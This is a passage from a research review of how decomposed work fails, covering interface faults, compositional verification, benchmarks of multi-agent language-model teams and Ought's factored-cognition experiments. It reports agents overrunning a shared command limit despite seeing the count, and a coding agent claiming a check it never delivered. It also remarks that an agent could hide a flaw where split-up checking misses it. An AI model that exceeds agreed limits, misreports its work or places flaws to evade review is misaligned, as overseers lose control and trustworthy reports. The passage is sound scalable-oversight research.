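If the steps are components, the formula implies that correct components always make a correct whole. A more realistic version also counts each interface as something that can go wrong.

Each of *n* components can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A tree, in which a single path connects any two components, needs only *n* − 1 links. The last two columns of the table assume that every component and every link has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault.

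| Components | Links in a tree | Possible pairs | Whole is right, tree | Whole is right, all pairs linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 91% | 86% |
| 20 | 19 | 190 | 68% | 12% |

When a system grows from 5 components to 20, the number of links in a tree connecting them rises from 4 to 19, but the number of possible pairs rises from 10 to 190. Real systems usually fall between these two extremes. The 54 components of the PW4098 aircraft engine could have had 2,862 interfaces, counting each direction separately. The design experts listed 569, about 20 per cent of that total, while a tree would have had at most 106.

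Pieces of work can depend on each other even when the people doing them never communicate. In the transit example, the two people estimating maintenance costs never exchanged a message, but their answers made sense together only if both assumed the same lifetime. Factored cognition looks much safer because it arranges the work as a tree, but the tree shows only who talks to whom, so counting its links would miss this dependency.

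### Promises and assumptions

Program verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, has an exact account of when correct parts make a correct whole. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each component has a guarantee, which is what it will do, and an assumption, which is what it needs from everything around it. JPL's navigation software, for example, could guarantee an accurate trajectory only if the thruster file was in newton-seconds.

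To apply the simplest rule, someone proves that one component reaches the goal whenever its assumption holds, and that the other always makes that assumption true. Together, the two components then reach the goal. On the orbiter, the second proof would have failed. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains that this rule never leads to a false conclusion, and that some suitable assumption exists whenever the conclusion is true. In the worst case, the assumption is a full description of the other component, which saves no work. A useful assumption is much simpler but difficult to find by hand.

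*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two programs that together find the largest number that divides two others. Each program holds one of the two numbers, and whichever holds the larger one subtracts the smaller from it. If program A starts with 12 and program B with 18, B reduces 18 to 6, then A reduces 12 to 6, and the answer is 6.

Now suppose that program A copies B's number and, a moment later, subtracts the copy from its own. A is unreliable by itself because B's number might change in between. It works only if B's number stays the same while A's is larger. B guarantees this because it changes its number only when that number is larger than A's. The pair is therefore correct, but a later change to B could break A even if nobody edits A's code.

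Reasoning about the whole is harder when two components rely on each other. Abadi and Lamport describe two programs that each hold a number, initially 0, and repeatedly copy the other's number. Each program guarantees that its number will stay at 0 as long as the other's does. When the programs run together, both numbers do stay at 0, because neither can change first. Each program also guarantees that its number will eventually become 1 if the other's does. This is equally true of each program separately, but when they run together, neither number ever becomes 1.

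A program can break a promise of "never" only at a particular moment, so if two programs rely on each other's promises, one would have to break its promise first. A promise of "eventually" can fail without any such moment. *A Logical View of Composition* therefore accepts circular reasoning for promises of the first kind, known as safety properties, under some further conditions. Two teams would make the mistake of relying on circular promises of "eventually" if each agreed to update its file format as soon as the other had done so, because both could wait forever.

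Chip designers run into these problems in practice. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues write in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* that designs are often too large to verify without assume-guarantee reasoning, but that circular properties, among other pitfalls, can make the results unsound.

In *Composition* (1998), Lamport himself later doubted that dividing proofs this way was worth the trouble, comparing it to checking a bridge design by breaking the bridge into smaller bridges. Engineers break their calculations into small steps, but those steps need not match the parts of the bridge. Lamport prefers to find an invariant, a fact about the whole system that is always true, and prove the result from it. If he is right, the best way to divide the work of producing an answer may differ from the best way to divide the work of checking it.

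Correct parts do make a correct whole if every assumption that matters is written down, other parts satisfy each assumption, the parts don't rely on each other in a circle for something to eventually happen, and their guarantees together meet the original aim. The transit comparison failed because the two estimates assumed different lifetimes. If both estimators had stated the lifetime they used, whoever merged their answers could have seen the mismatch. However, people can write down only the assumptions they notice. Many faults in the AT&T survey arose because programmers did not know they needed some piece of information.

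### Situations that look the same

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) applies related ideas to teams of AI agents. Heng, who works at the company Tote AI, describes two ways a team can fail even when every agent acts reasonably.

A team can fail because two situations look the same to every agent but call for different actions. Heng proves that an agent can be sure of acting correctly only if some single action is right in every situation that fits what it sees. If *k* situations look the same and each needs a different action, no strategy can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*. The agent has the same information in all *k* situations, so it chooses each action with the same probability in each. The probabilities of the *k* right actions add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is 1/*k* or less. Thinking longer or talking to each other does not help if no agent has the fact that distinguishes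 the situations.

A person who checks one component can be in the same position. For example, someone who sees only one of the transit maintenance estimates may not know which lifetime the other covers.

Heng tested the theorem with 40 logs in which three teams changed, reversed and restored a shared setting. An AI model had to name the current version. When the last of the 60 events was hidden, three answers were possible, so guessing would have got about 13 of the 40 right. The model got between 12 and 17 right, whether it reasoned for longer, worked with a second agent as verifier or took a majority vote. When Heng added one sentence stating the current version, the model got all 40 right.

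This outcome was almost inevitable, because Heng had removed the only information that could distinguish the three answers. The test confirms the theorem but does not measure how often real agents lack a crucial fact. The model's stated confidence fell from 100 per cent to between 35 and 45 per cent when the event was hidden, so its confidence did reflect the missing information. The problem the theorem describes also causes no harm where one cautious action, such as stopping to ask, is acceptable in every situation.

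### Pieces that agree only in pairs

A team can also have all the facts and still produce pieces that cannot all fit together. Suppose that pieces A and B must use the same file format, B and C must use the same format, and A and C must use different ones. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but all three cannot, so checking them two at a time would not reveal the conflict.

Heng's main illustration is a beam whose length three agents record in different units. The design agent converts 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres. The fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches. The cost agent correctly converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016. Each conversion looks plausible, but the full loop changes the beam's recorded length.

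The beam is a weaker example than the file formats because one of its parts is wrong. A reviewer who knew how long an inch is could have found the mistake by checking that conversion alone. Going around the loop shows that some conversion is wrong but not which one, and it would miss two errors that cancel out. If the cost agent had also used 25 millimetres to the inch, the beam would have come back as exactly 1 metre, even though the fabrication agent's figure was still 40 inches instead of 39.37.

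Whether checking pairs is enough depends on how the agents' work overlaps. According to a result from database theory that Heng draws on, pieces that agree in pairs always fit into some whole if the overlaps between agents form a tree, but may not if the overlaps contain a loop. A team in which everyone reconciles their work only with a coordinator forms a tree, provided the coordinator holds all the shared facts. The transit comparison did not meet this condition because nobody held the lifetime.

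For reversible conversions such as units, a checker needs one comparison for each independent loop. In a connected network, the number of independent loops is the number of links minus the number of components, plus one. The beam has 3 links and 3 agents, so one comparison is enough. Twenty components linked in a tree need no comparisons, while twenty with every pair linked need 171. This shortcut doesn't work for other kinds of requirement. For any group size, Heng constructs a set of requirements that is compatible in every group of that size but impossible to satisfy as a whole.

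### Conflicts in merged work

Heng looked for conflicts of this kind in ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for a subject, in this case organising conferences. Matching programs link terms from two vocabularies as having the same meaning. Each link can look reasonable, yet a chain of links through several vocabularies can equate two different terms in one vocabulary, such as a class and its own subclass.

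For one experiment, Heng built 40 tasks from real sets of proposed links that contained such a conflict.

| Who curated the links | Tasks with a hidden conflict left |
|---|---|
| One agent that saw every link | 0 of 40 |
| A separate agent for each pair of vocabularies | 9 of 40 |
| Separate agents, plus a check of each pair | 9 of 40 |
| Separate agents, plus a check of the whole network | 0 of 40 |

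The whole-network check found all nine conflicts, but the agents removed 47 links to resolve them, because the check alerted every agent along a chain and each one dropped its own link. The removals slightly reduced the overall quality of the matches.

With only 40 tasks, the true rate for split work could plausibly lie anywhere from 12 to 38 per cent. Heng also selected those tasks because they contained a conflict, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary merges. Heng found hidden conflicts in 23 of 45 networks that matching programs produced between 2018 and 2024, which is better evidence that the problem occurs naturally. But that figure is the number of networks with at least one conflict, not the share of errors that are conflicts, and Heng treats each conflict only as a warning that one of the links may be wrong.

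### A limit that nobody enforces

A team can also exceed a shared limit when nobody is responsible for the total. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each sees that nothing has been spent, each can reasonably spend 6, for a total of 12.

In Heng's test, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands on a software task. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all 5 runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see the running count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but they still exceeded the limit in 4 of 5 runs. When the software refused the 21st command, teams stayed within the limit in all 5 runs and made about as much progress as before. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier worked too.

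Five runs of one task with one model are very little evidence about how often teams exceed a shared limit. The result of zero overruns also follows from the design, since the software refuses the 21st command. Heng concludes that a shared limit needs an owner, and that showing everyone the count is not enough. But an agent that sees a count above 20 and runs another command is ignoring a rule it had the information to follow, so some of the overruns with the count displayed look more like component faults.

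Enforcement can easily apply to the wrong thing. In an earlier version of the test, Heng's software protected an internal tally but didn't count the teams' actual commands, and the enforcement made no difference to the results.

### Location without frequency

Theory predicts that checking components one at a time will miss conflicts between their unstated assumptions, facts missing from every component, and totals that can't be worked out from any single component. Checking pairs will miss some conflicts that appear only when three or more components are linked in a loop. These predictions depend on what information each worker has, so they apply to people and to AI systems, including stronger models. An agent that builds an argument to hide a flaw could also use these predictions to decide where to put the flaw.

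The split of faults between components and interfaces depends on error rates that the theory does not supply. Suppose each of 20 components has a 1 per cent chance of a fault. If 19 interfaces join them in a tree and each also has a 1 per cent chance, interfaces account for 49 per cent of the expected faults. If each interface in the tree has only a 0.1 per cent chance, their share falls to 9 per cent. If all 190 pairs of components are joined at that lower rate, the share is 49 per cent again. The published AT&T figure of 49 per cent would fit either the first system or the last.

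Even similar tasks can have very different error rates. Of the 219 failed runs on Wan and colleagues' 20-subtask chains, 169 (77 per cent) brought the simulated system to the correct final state and failed only because the grader rejected the agent's answer. Two of the nine simulated systems accounted for 167 of those 169 runs, so the failures may not reflect a general weakness at the last interface, between the agent and its user.

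## Failures in teams of AI agents

Records and experiments are needed to estimate the error rates that theory does not determine, and researchers have begun to collect both for teams of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that works on a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, with different roles or different information, that exchange messages and produce a single result.

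### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven popular frameworks, the software that gives agents their roles and passes messages between them. Two of these, MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitate a software company, with separate agents for jobs such as programming and testing. The latest version covers 1,642 traces (complete logs of runs) and sorts the problems into 14 failure modes, a scheme known as MAST.

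Human labellers agreed closely about which failure modes a trace contained, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Cemri and colleagues also used a language model to label traces, and its kappa was 0.77.

System design accounts for 44.2 per cent of the recorded failures, inter-agent misalignment for 32.3 per cent and weak verification for 23.5 per cent. One run can contain several failures. The same paper also gives shares, in the same order, of 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 per cent for a set of 210 traces, and 37.2, 31.4 and 31.4 per cent in one of its figures. System design is the largest category in all three sets, but the share for verification varies by about ten points.

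Failure labels from a language model also need some caution. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, researchers gave three extra models the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure. The models sometimes gave different reasons for the same failed run.

### How many of these are interface faults?

None of MAST's three categories matches the software studies' definition of an interface fault. If each agent counts as a component, MAST's 14 failure modes fall into five groups.

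| Failure modes | MAST category | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | Inter-agent misalignment | 9.6% |
| Restarting the conversation, drifting off the task, acting against one's own reasoning | Inter-agent misalignment | 22.8% |
| Disobeying the task specification or the role specification | System design | 13.3% |
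| Repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | System design | 30.9% |
| Stopping too early, checking too little, checking incorrectly | Verification | 23.5% |

Only the modes in the first row clearly meet the definition, because they concern information that another agent or the user has. An agent working alone can drift off its task or act against its own reasoning. Acting against its own reasoning is the largest mode in the misalignment category, at 13.2 per cent, and a reviewer could often find it by reading one agent's log.

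Specification faults are harder to classify because MAST does not separate agents that break a clear instruction from agents that were given an unclear one. A reviewer who has the instruction can see the first kind of fault in that agent's work alone, as with the units in SM_FORCES. The second kind lies in how the work was split. Adding the third row to the misalignment category raises the interface share from 32 to 46 per cent, and also adding the rest of the system-design category raises it to 77 per cent.

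The last row covers checks that missed a fault, rather than the original fault. If that row is excluded, the narrowest count of interface faults rises from 10 to 12 per cent, and the full misalignment category rises from 32 to 42 per cent.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites the widest count, by Cemri and colleagues, for the claim that 79 per cent of failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the limits of the underlying model. That figure is the sum of the 41.8 and 36.9 per cent above. But MAST records what agents did, not whether a better model would have avoided it, and one of the failures it records, an agent acting against its own reasoning, looks like a limit of the model.

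Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, re-examined traces with the misalignment label for cases where one agent failed to take account of what another knew. They excluded 258 of an initial 423 traces because the agent's partner in those mathematics runs was a program that only executed code. They then read 242 traces from four other frameworks and found 39 clear cases, or 16 per cent.

The true share is probably above 16 per cent, because their test was strict and required a trace to contain enough evidence to show what the agent should have done instead. An agent that misuses a program for running code may also have committed an interface fault in the software sense. The share also seems to depend on the model. In MetaGPT, Ishfaq and Melo found clear cases in 28 of 53 traces from GPT-4o, 4 of 47 from Claude and none of 86 from CodeLlama.

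Some failure modes exist only because of how people connect the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep private information and may work for different people. Repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations do not arise among these agents in the form MAST describes, because each agent has its own record of the conversation. Those three modes make up 21 per cent of the failures in MAST. Other failures occur instead, such as an agent never learning that another has a useful ability.

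### Frequent failures and decisive ones

A common failure mode may have little effect on whether a run succeeds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to AI agents that carry out investigations. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem.

Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones much better. It appeared in 66 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14 per cent of its successful ones, compared with 83 and 43 per cent for Kimi K2 and 94 and 50 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. This is only a correlation, since a hard task makes both the work and the checking more difficult. However, when Cemri and colleagues added a check of the whole output against the task's overall aim, success improved by 15.6 per cent.

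### Debates that end in the wrong answer

In another common arrangement, every agent answers the whole question, reads the other agents' answers and may then revise its own. Researchers call this debate too, although it differs from Irving and colleagues' proposal, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Nobody splits the question, so faults can arise only inside an agent or when the agents exchange and merge their answers.

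Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer. They built a taxonomy of failures from the 3,211 wrong runs that lasted more than one round. In 94.9 per cent of those runs, the agents failed to recover from an error, for example by ignoring a correction. In 83.4 per cent, they reached agreement badly, often too early.

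These percentages are less impressive than they look because they cover only runs that ended wrongly. A debate that makes a mistake and ends with it has, almost by definition, failed to recover. Pitre and colleagues therefore also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly, using a model that was not given the outcome, and adjusted the comparison for the mix of subjects. Even among the correct debates, 91.2 per cent contained at least one error.

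| Type of error | Debates that ended correctly | Debates that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Poor consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in debates that ended right and debates that ended wrong, which suggests that isolated mistakes did not decide the outcome. But the labels do not measure how serious each mistake was, so the mistakes in the wrong debates may have been harder to correct.

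Exchanging answers still did more good than harm overall. Across six sets of questions, 21 per cent of debates began with a wrong majority and ended with the right answer, while 4 per cent went from right to wrong. Much of the gain came from medical questions, where 56 per cent of debates changed from wrong to right. On questions of ethical judgement, only 3 per cent changed from wrong to right, while 12 per cent changed from right to wrong.

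On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting the agents look up evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Faulty reasoning became less common in the larger teams, but they more often overrode a correct answer held by a minority of agents, so the extra agents moved some of the errors from individual reasoning to the step where answers are combined.

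### The same puzzle for one agent and for two

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that fails in a team would have done better alone, which a failure record cannot show. It uses 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent can usually solve. These include spatial puzzles such as finding a route through a maze, relational puzzles such as answering questions about a family tree, and constraint puzzles such as scheduling meetings. The researchers split each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which was enough to solve it.

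Eleven models from seven providers attempted the puzzles under three conditions. In the first, one agent saw the whole puzzle. In the second, one agent received both partial views and had to combine them. In the third, two copies of the same model received one view each and exchanged messages until one gave a final answer. Each model attempted each puzzle 50 times under each condition, and a program scored the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

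| Average score | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One agent, both partial views | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Two agents, one view each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Pairs of agents scored on average 28 per cent lower than a single agent, a gap that Sun and colleagues call the collaboration tax. The gap was 44 per cent on spatial puzzles, 24 per cent on relational puzzles and 15 per cent on constraint puzzles.

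In the second condition, a single agent had to combine the two views itself and kept 93 to 97 per cent of its score, so combining them was not very difficult. Between 80 and 86 per cent of the total loss appeared only when the views went to separate agents.

### Where the conversations went wrong

To find the causes, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations without suggesting any categories to it. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and then into four stages of a conversation:

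- Grounding means basing every claim on something that one of the agents can see. On one street map, an agent listed walls with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner's map did not show walls, and the partner accepted the list.
- Querying means asking for missing facts. Two agents with a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues but never asked each other for what they lacked. They got one of the 12 details right.
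- Integration means writing down the combined facts before deciding. One pair in a maze agreed on the first move and then ended the conversation.
- Rechecking, which Sun and colleagues call re-derivation, means that the second agent works through the answer again. In another maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall on its proposed route, declared that square clear, and finished without waiting for its partner.

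At least two of the four stages went wrong in 67 per cent of the failed runs. None went wrong in 13 per cent, so errors in these stages do not explain every failure.

Some of the faults in these examples could also be found by checking one agent alone. A reviewer with the first agent's street map could have found the swapped rows and columns without seeing anything from its partner, and the contradiction about the wall is visible within a single message. The figure of 80 to 86 per cent measures how much dividing the work lowered the score, which is not the same as the share of interface faults, meaning those that someone checking each agent separately would miss.

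### Repairing part of the loss with instructions

Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the agents' prompts, one for each stage. Agents had to cite a source for every quantity, ask their partner a specific question, and list the combined facts before proposing an answer. Neither agent could finish until the other had shown that it had redone the work.

The instructions recovered 38 per cent of the loss (95 per cent confidence interval, 24 to 52 per cent). They recovered 27 per cent on spatial puzzles, 41 per cent on relational ones and 52 per cent on constraint puzzles. The agents used slightly fewer turns but wrote about 43 per cent more text.

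The instruction to recheck mattered most. Pairs given the other three without it recovered only 10 per cent of the loss. Leaving out the instruction to list the combined facts hardly changed the result. The best combination of instructions varied between types of puzzle, and many of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

The size of the repair is less clear. The 38 per cent corresponds to a rise of 0.079 in the average score, but a separate comparison in the same paper, over 31 of the puzzles, shows a rise of about half that, from 0.402 to 0.439. Either way, some of the loss came from habits that a prompt can change, but most of it remained.

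Real projects differ from these puzzles in ways that could make the loss larger or smaller. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that one agent could solve alone, so the pairs had little to gain from sharing the work. They also tested only pairs, and a program could check the answer to each puzzle.

### Coding in parallel

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task. Two agents each added a feature to the same open-source program, working in separate copies of the code. They could message each other at any time but could not see each other's changes. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran human-written tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

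The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 software libraries. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of them, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Khatua and colleagues used a small model to resolve trivial merge conflicts, such as those caused only by formatting, so these conflicts do not explain the difference.

The researchers deliberately chose features that might conflict. In 77 per cent of tasks, even the reference solutions for the two features clashed when merged without coordination, although both features could work in the same program. A manager would often avoid giving such closely connected jobs to two people at once. The results therefore show how well agents handled difficult interfaces and don't indicate how often parallel coding fails in general.

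Messages between agents prevented many merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, much of it about who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents agreed on the line ranges but never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged smoothly, but the program failed its tests. The mismatch resembles that in the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file, which eventually had the right format but still had the wrong units.

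The conflict rate was 29.4 per cent when an agent shared a plan in the first turn and 51.5 per cent when none did. The agents that planned early may have been better at the tasks for other reasons, but the pattern held in seven of eight difficulty bands.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down.

| Main cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| One agent clearly explained its work, but the other acted as if that work did not exist | 42% |
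| An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| The agents failed to share information or answer questions | 26% |

Only the last group consists mainly of missing communication. In the first group, the receiving agent had the information but did not use it. A reviewer could spot that fault by comparing the agent's code with the messages it received, without reading the partner's code. Broken promises are also often visible in one agent's work. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and reported doing so, but the merged program did not contain the check. The partner could not have known, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

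### More agents on the same program

In a smaller test by Khatua and colleagues with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. These tasks must have been easier than most in the benchmark, since pairs of agents succeeded on only about 25 per cent of the full set.

The success rate fell faster than it would if each agent had an independent chance of ruining the result, but more slowly than if each pair of agents did. Based on the rate for two agents, the first assumption gives a success rate of 57 per cent for three agents and 47 per cent for four. The second gives 32 per cent and 10 per cent, because three agents form three pairs and four agents form six. Three data points from 46 tasks are too few to show which kind of fault was responsible, but they fit a mixture of the two.

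### Tasks that suit a team

Dividing the work can also help a great deal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. All used the same tools and prompts, and teams and single agents had similar computing budgets. The study used up to nine models per task set and tested 260 combinations of model, task set and agent arrangement.

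In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents talk to each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct contact between agents. The table shows the average change in score compared with a single agent.

| Type of task | Best team | Worst team |
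|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software problems | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Every kind of team did better than a single agent at financial analysis. A single agent searched news and company filings one after another and often did not cover enough of them, while a team could search several sources at once. The searches depended little on each other, so the interfaces were simple.

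Planning in Minecraft was the opposite case. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Splitting the task this way added messages and saved no work.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text the agents produced. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

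The scores show that the larger numbers cannot be ratios of failed tasks. On the Minecraft tasks, a single agent failed 43 per cent of the time, so no team could fail more than 2.3 times as often, and the worst team failed 1.9 times as often. On financial analysis, the best team failed 0.57 times as often as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues credit the coordinator's review with limiting the spread of errors, but a coordinator that catches one agent's bad answer can still divide the work badly. Centralised teams did best at financial analysis, yet their scores fell by 50 per cent on the Minecraft tasks and 19 per cent on the command-line tasks.

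### Whether stronger models close the gap

Kim and colleagues found that teams generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. This threshold is only a rough guide. On the workplace tasks, a single agent scored 63 per cent and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The statistical model behind it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks for each combination.

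Stronger models lost less from working in pairs on the puzzles that Sun and colleagues used. The weakest models lost about half their score, while GPT-5 lost about 6 per cent, scoring 0.99 alone and 0.93 as a pair. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone.

One strong member could also make up for much of a partner's weakness. Two copies of the small model GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87. A mixed pair scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61.

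CooperBench found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone, while the success rate of two weaker Qwen models fell less. The Qwen models seldom succeeded even alone, so their rate had little room to fall, and the smaller drop does not show that they cooperated better. The gap between solo and paired success was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. As models improve, tasks that are now hard will become medium-difficulty, so the average gap could persist on new tasks even if it shrinks on old ones.

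Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 forecasting questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They organised its copies in five ways while keeping the tools and prompts the same. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two of the five. With only 100 questions, they could have missed a real difference. They also turned off web search, so the agents had no separate sources to divide among themselves.

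They also relay a criticism by Ao and colleagues that applies to most studies of agent teams. A team that makes more searches or reads more text than a single agent may do better because of the extra information rather than the way its members work together. The second condition in *The Collaboration Tax*, where one agent received both partial views, separates these two effects.

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, so CooperBench's 25 per cent probably understates what current coding agents can do together. Testing whether the gap between one agent and two has also narrowed would require rerunning the same tasks in both setups with current models.

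A single strong agent given all the work must still fit the pieces together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures, including a 2024 test in which models planned trips of several days. GPT-4 often met individual requirements but met all of them only 0.6 per cent of the time. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10 per cent, and the best reported system, which used separate programs and critics to check the plans, reached about 65 per cent.

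## Experiments on decomposed reasoning

Most studies of agent teams measure whether a team gets its work done. A smaller group of experiments tests whether decomposition helps people supervise reasoning they could not easily do or check alone. Few experimenters separately counted errors in splitting the task, solving the pieces and combining the results, but their reports often contain enough detail to work out roughly where the errors occurred.

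### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought wanted to know whether people could solve a hard problem if each person worked on it only briefly. In late 2018 it ran an experiment called Relay, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The players decided how to divide the problem.

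The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four, but they spent only about 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, so many problems got little more time than a single person would have needed. Ought (2018) also noted in a progress update that some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, which made it hard to blame the failures on decomposition.

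The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem. A one-line bug, a wrong starting value for the first digit of a number, was still in the code at the end and probably contributed to the failure. This was a leaf error, and someone with enough time could have found it by reading the program. But each player had only ten minutes to read the notes, understand the problem and search the code.

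One participant recalled in a comment on the write-up that some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, so reading them took the whole turn. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The usefulness of a turn therefore depended heavily on how well earlier players had split the problem.

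### Trees of questions

Relay players could see the whole problem, but in Mosaic, another of Ought's apps, each participant saw one question and could either answer it or pass subquestions to other people. Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly using reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. People usually had 90 seconds per turn.

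A question that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split into pieces, so the participants finished only a few. Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In March 2019, Ought stopped dividing the work and began dividing the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that experts and AI systems can already produce good answers to some questions, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, one from an honest expert and one from an expert trying to mislead. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question started another contest of the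 same kind with a new judge.

Dividing the evaluation still produced large trees of subquestions. One was unfinished after more than two months, though 22 people had completed 195 assignments across 42 subquestions. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as in debate. It also began giving the same question to several judges, because even skilled people made careless mistakes. Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably identify the honest answer.

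### Where the judges went wrong

The next experiment came closer to counting errors by stage. Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews and write claims about them that were very likely true or very likely false. An expert split each claim into subclaims and attached short quotations as evidence, and a second expert added quotations that undermined them. Judges then saw one step at a time. Some decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim (a leaf), and others decided whether the subclaims supported the main claim (the merge). A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

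Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. With the settings Ought used to study mistakes, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so it was right about 28 of the 49. Ought then looked for the causes of these errors and often found more than one for the same claim.

| Reason for the mistake | Among 9 false claims accepted | Among 12 true claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 | – |
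| A step was too complex | 8 | – |
| The expert who built the argument made a mistake | – | 8 |
| The evidence was too ambiguous or indirect | 3 | 6 |
| The claim was not clearly true or false | 3 | 5 |
| The opposing quotations were poorly chosen | 2 | – |

Most of the false claims that were accepted got through because judges made mistakes on individual steps, while most of the true claims that were rejected failed because of how an expert had written or split them. Under Ought's method, one weak step is enough to reject a claim, so a bad split often makes a true claim look false.

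False claims got through because of mistakes in both the leaves and the merge. In one case, the subclaims correctly stated that a reviewer had emphasised a film's political content and was excited that the film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political message had reached the world, but the reviewer was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The mistake was in the merge, and the judge could have noticed that the main claim didn't follow from the subclaims.

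In another case, a reviewer called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", and the false claim described them as high-school students. Other details in the review suggested that they were adults, but these were scattered over a text too long to quote. The leaf judge's conclusion was reasonable given the quotations, so a second judge with the same quotations could easily have agreed.

The results depended on the settings. By choosing them after seeing the data, Ought could reduce the false claims accepted to 1, but the method then rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. The count of reasons is mainly useful for showing that errors can arise both in dividing an argument and in judging its parts.

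### Summaries of summaries

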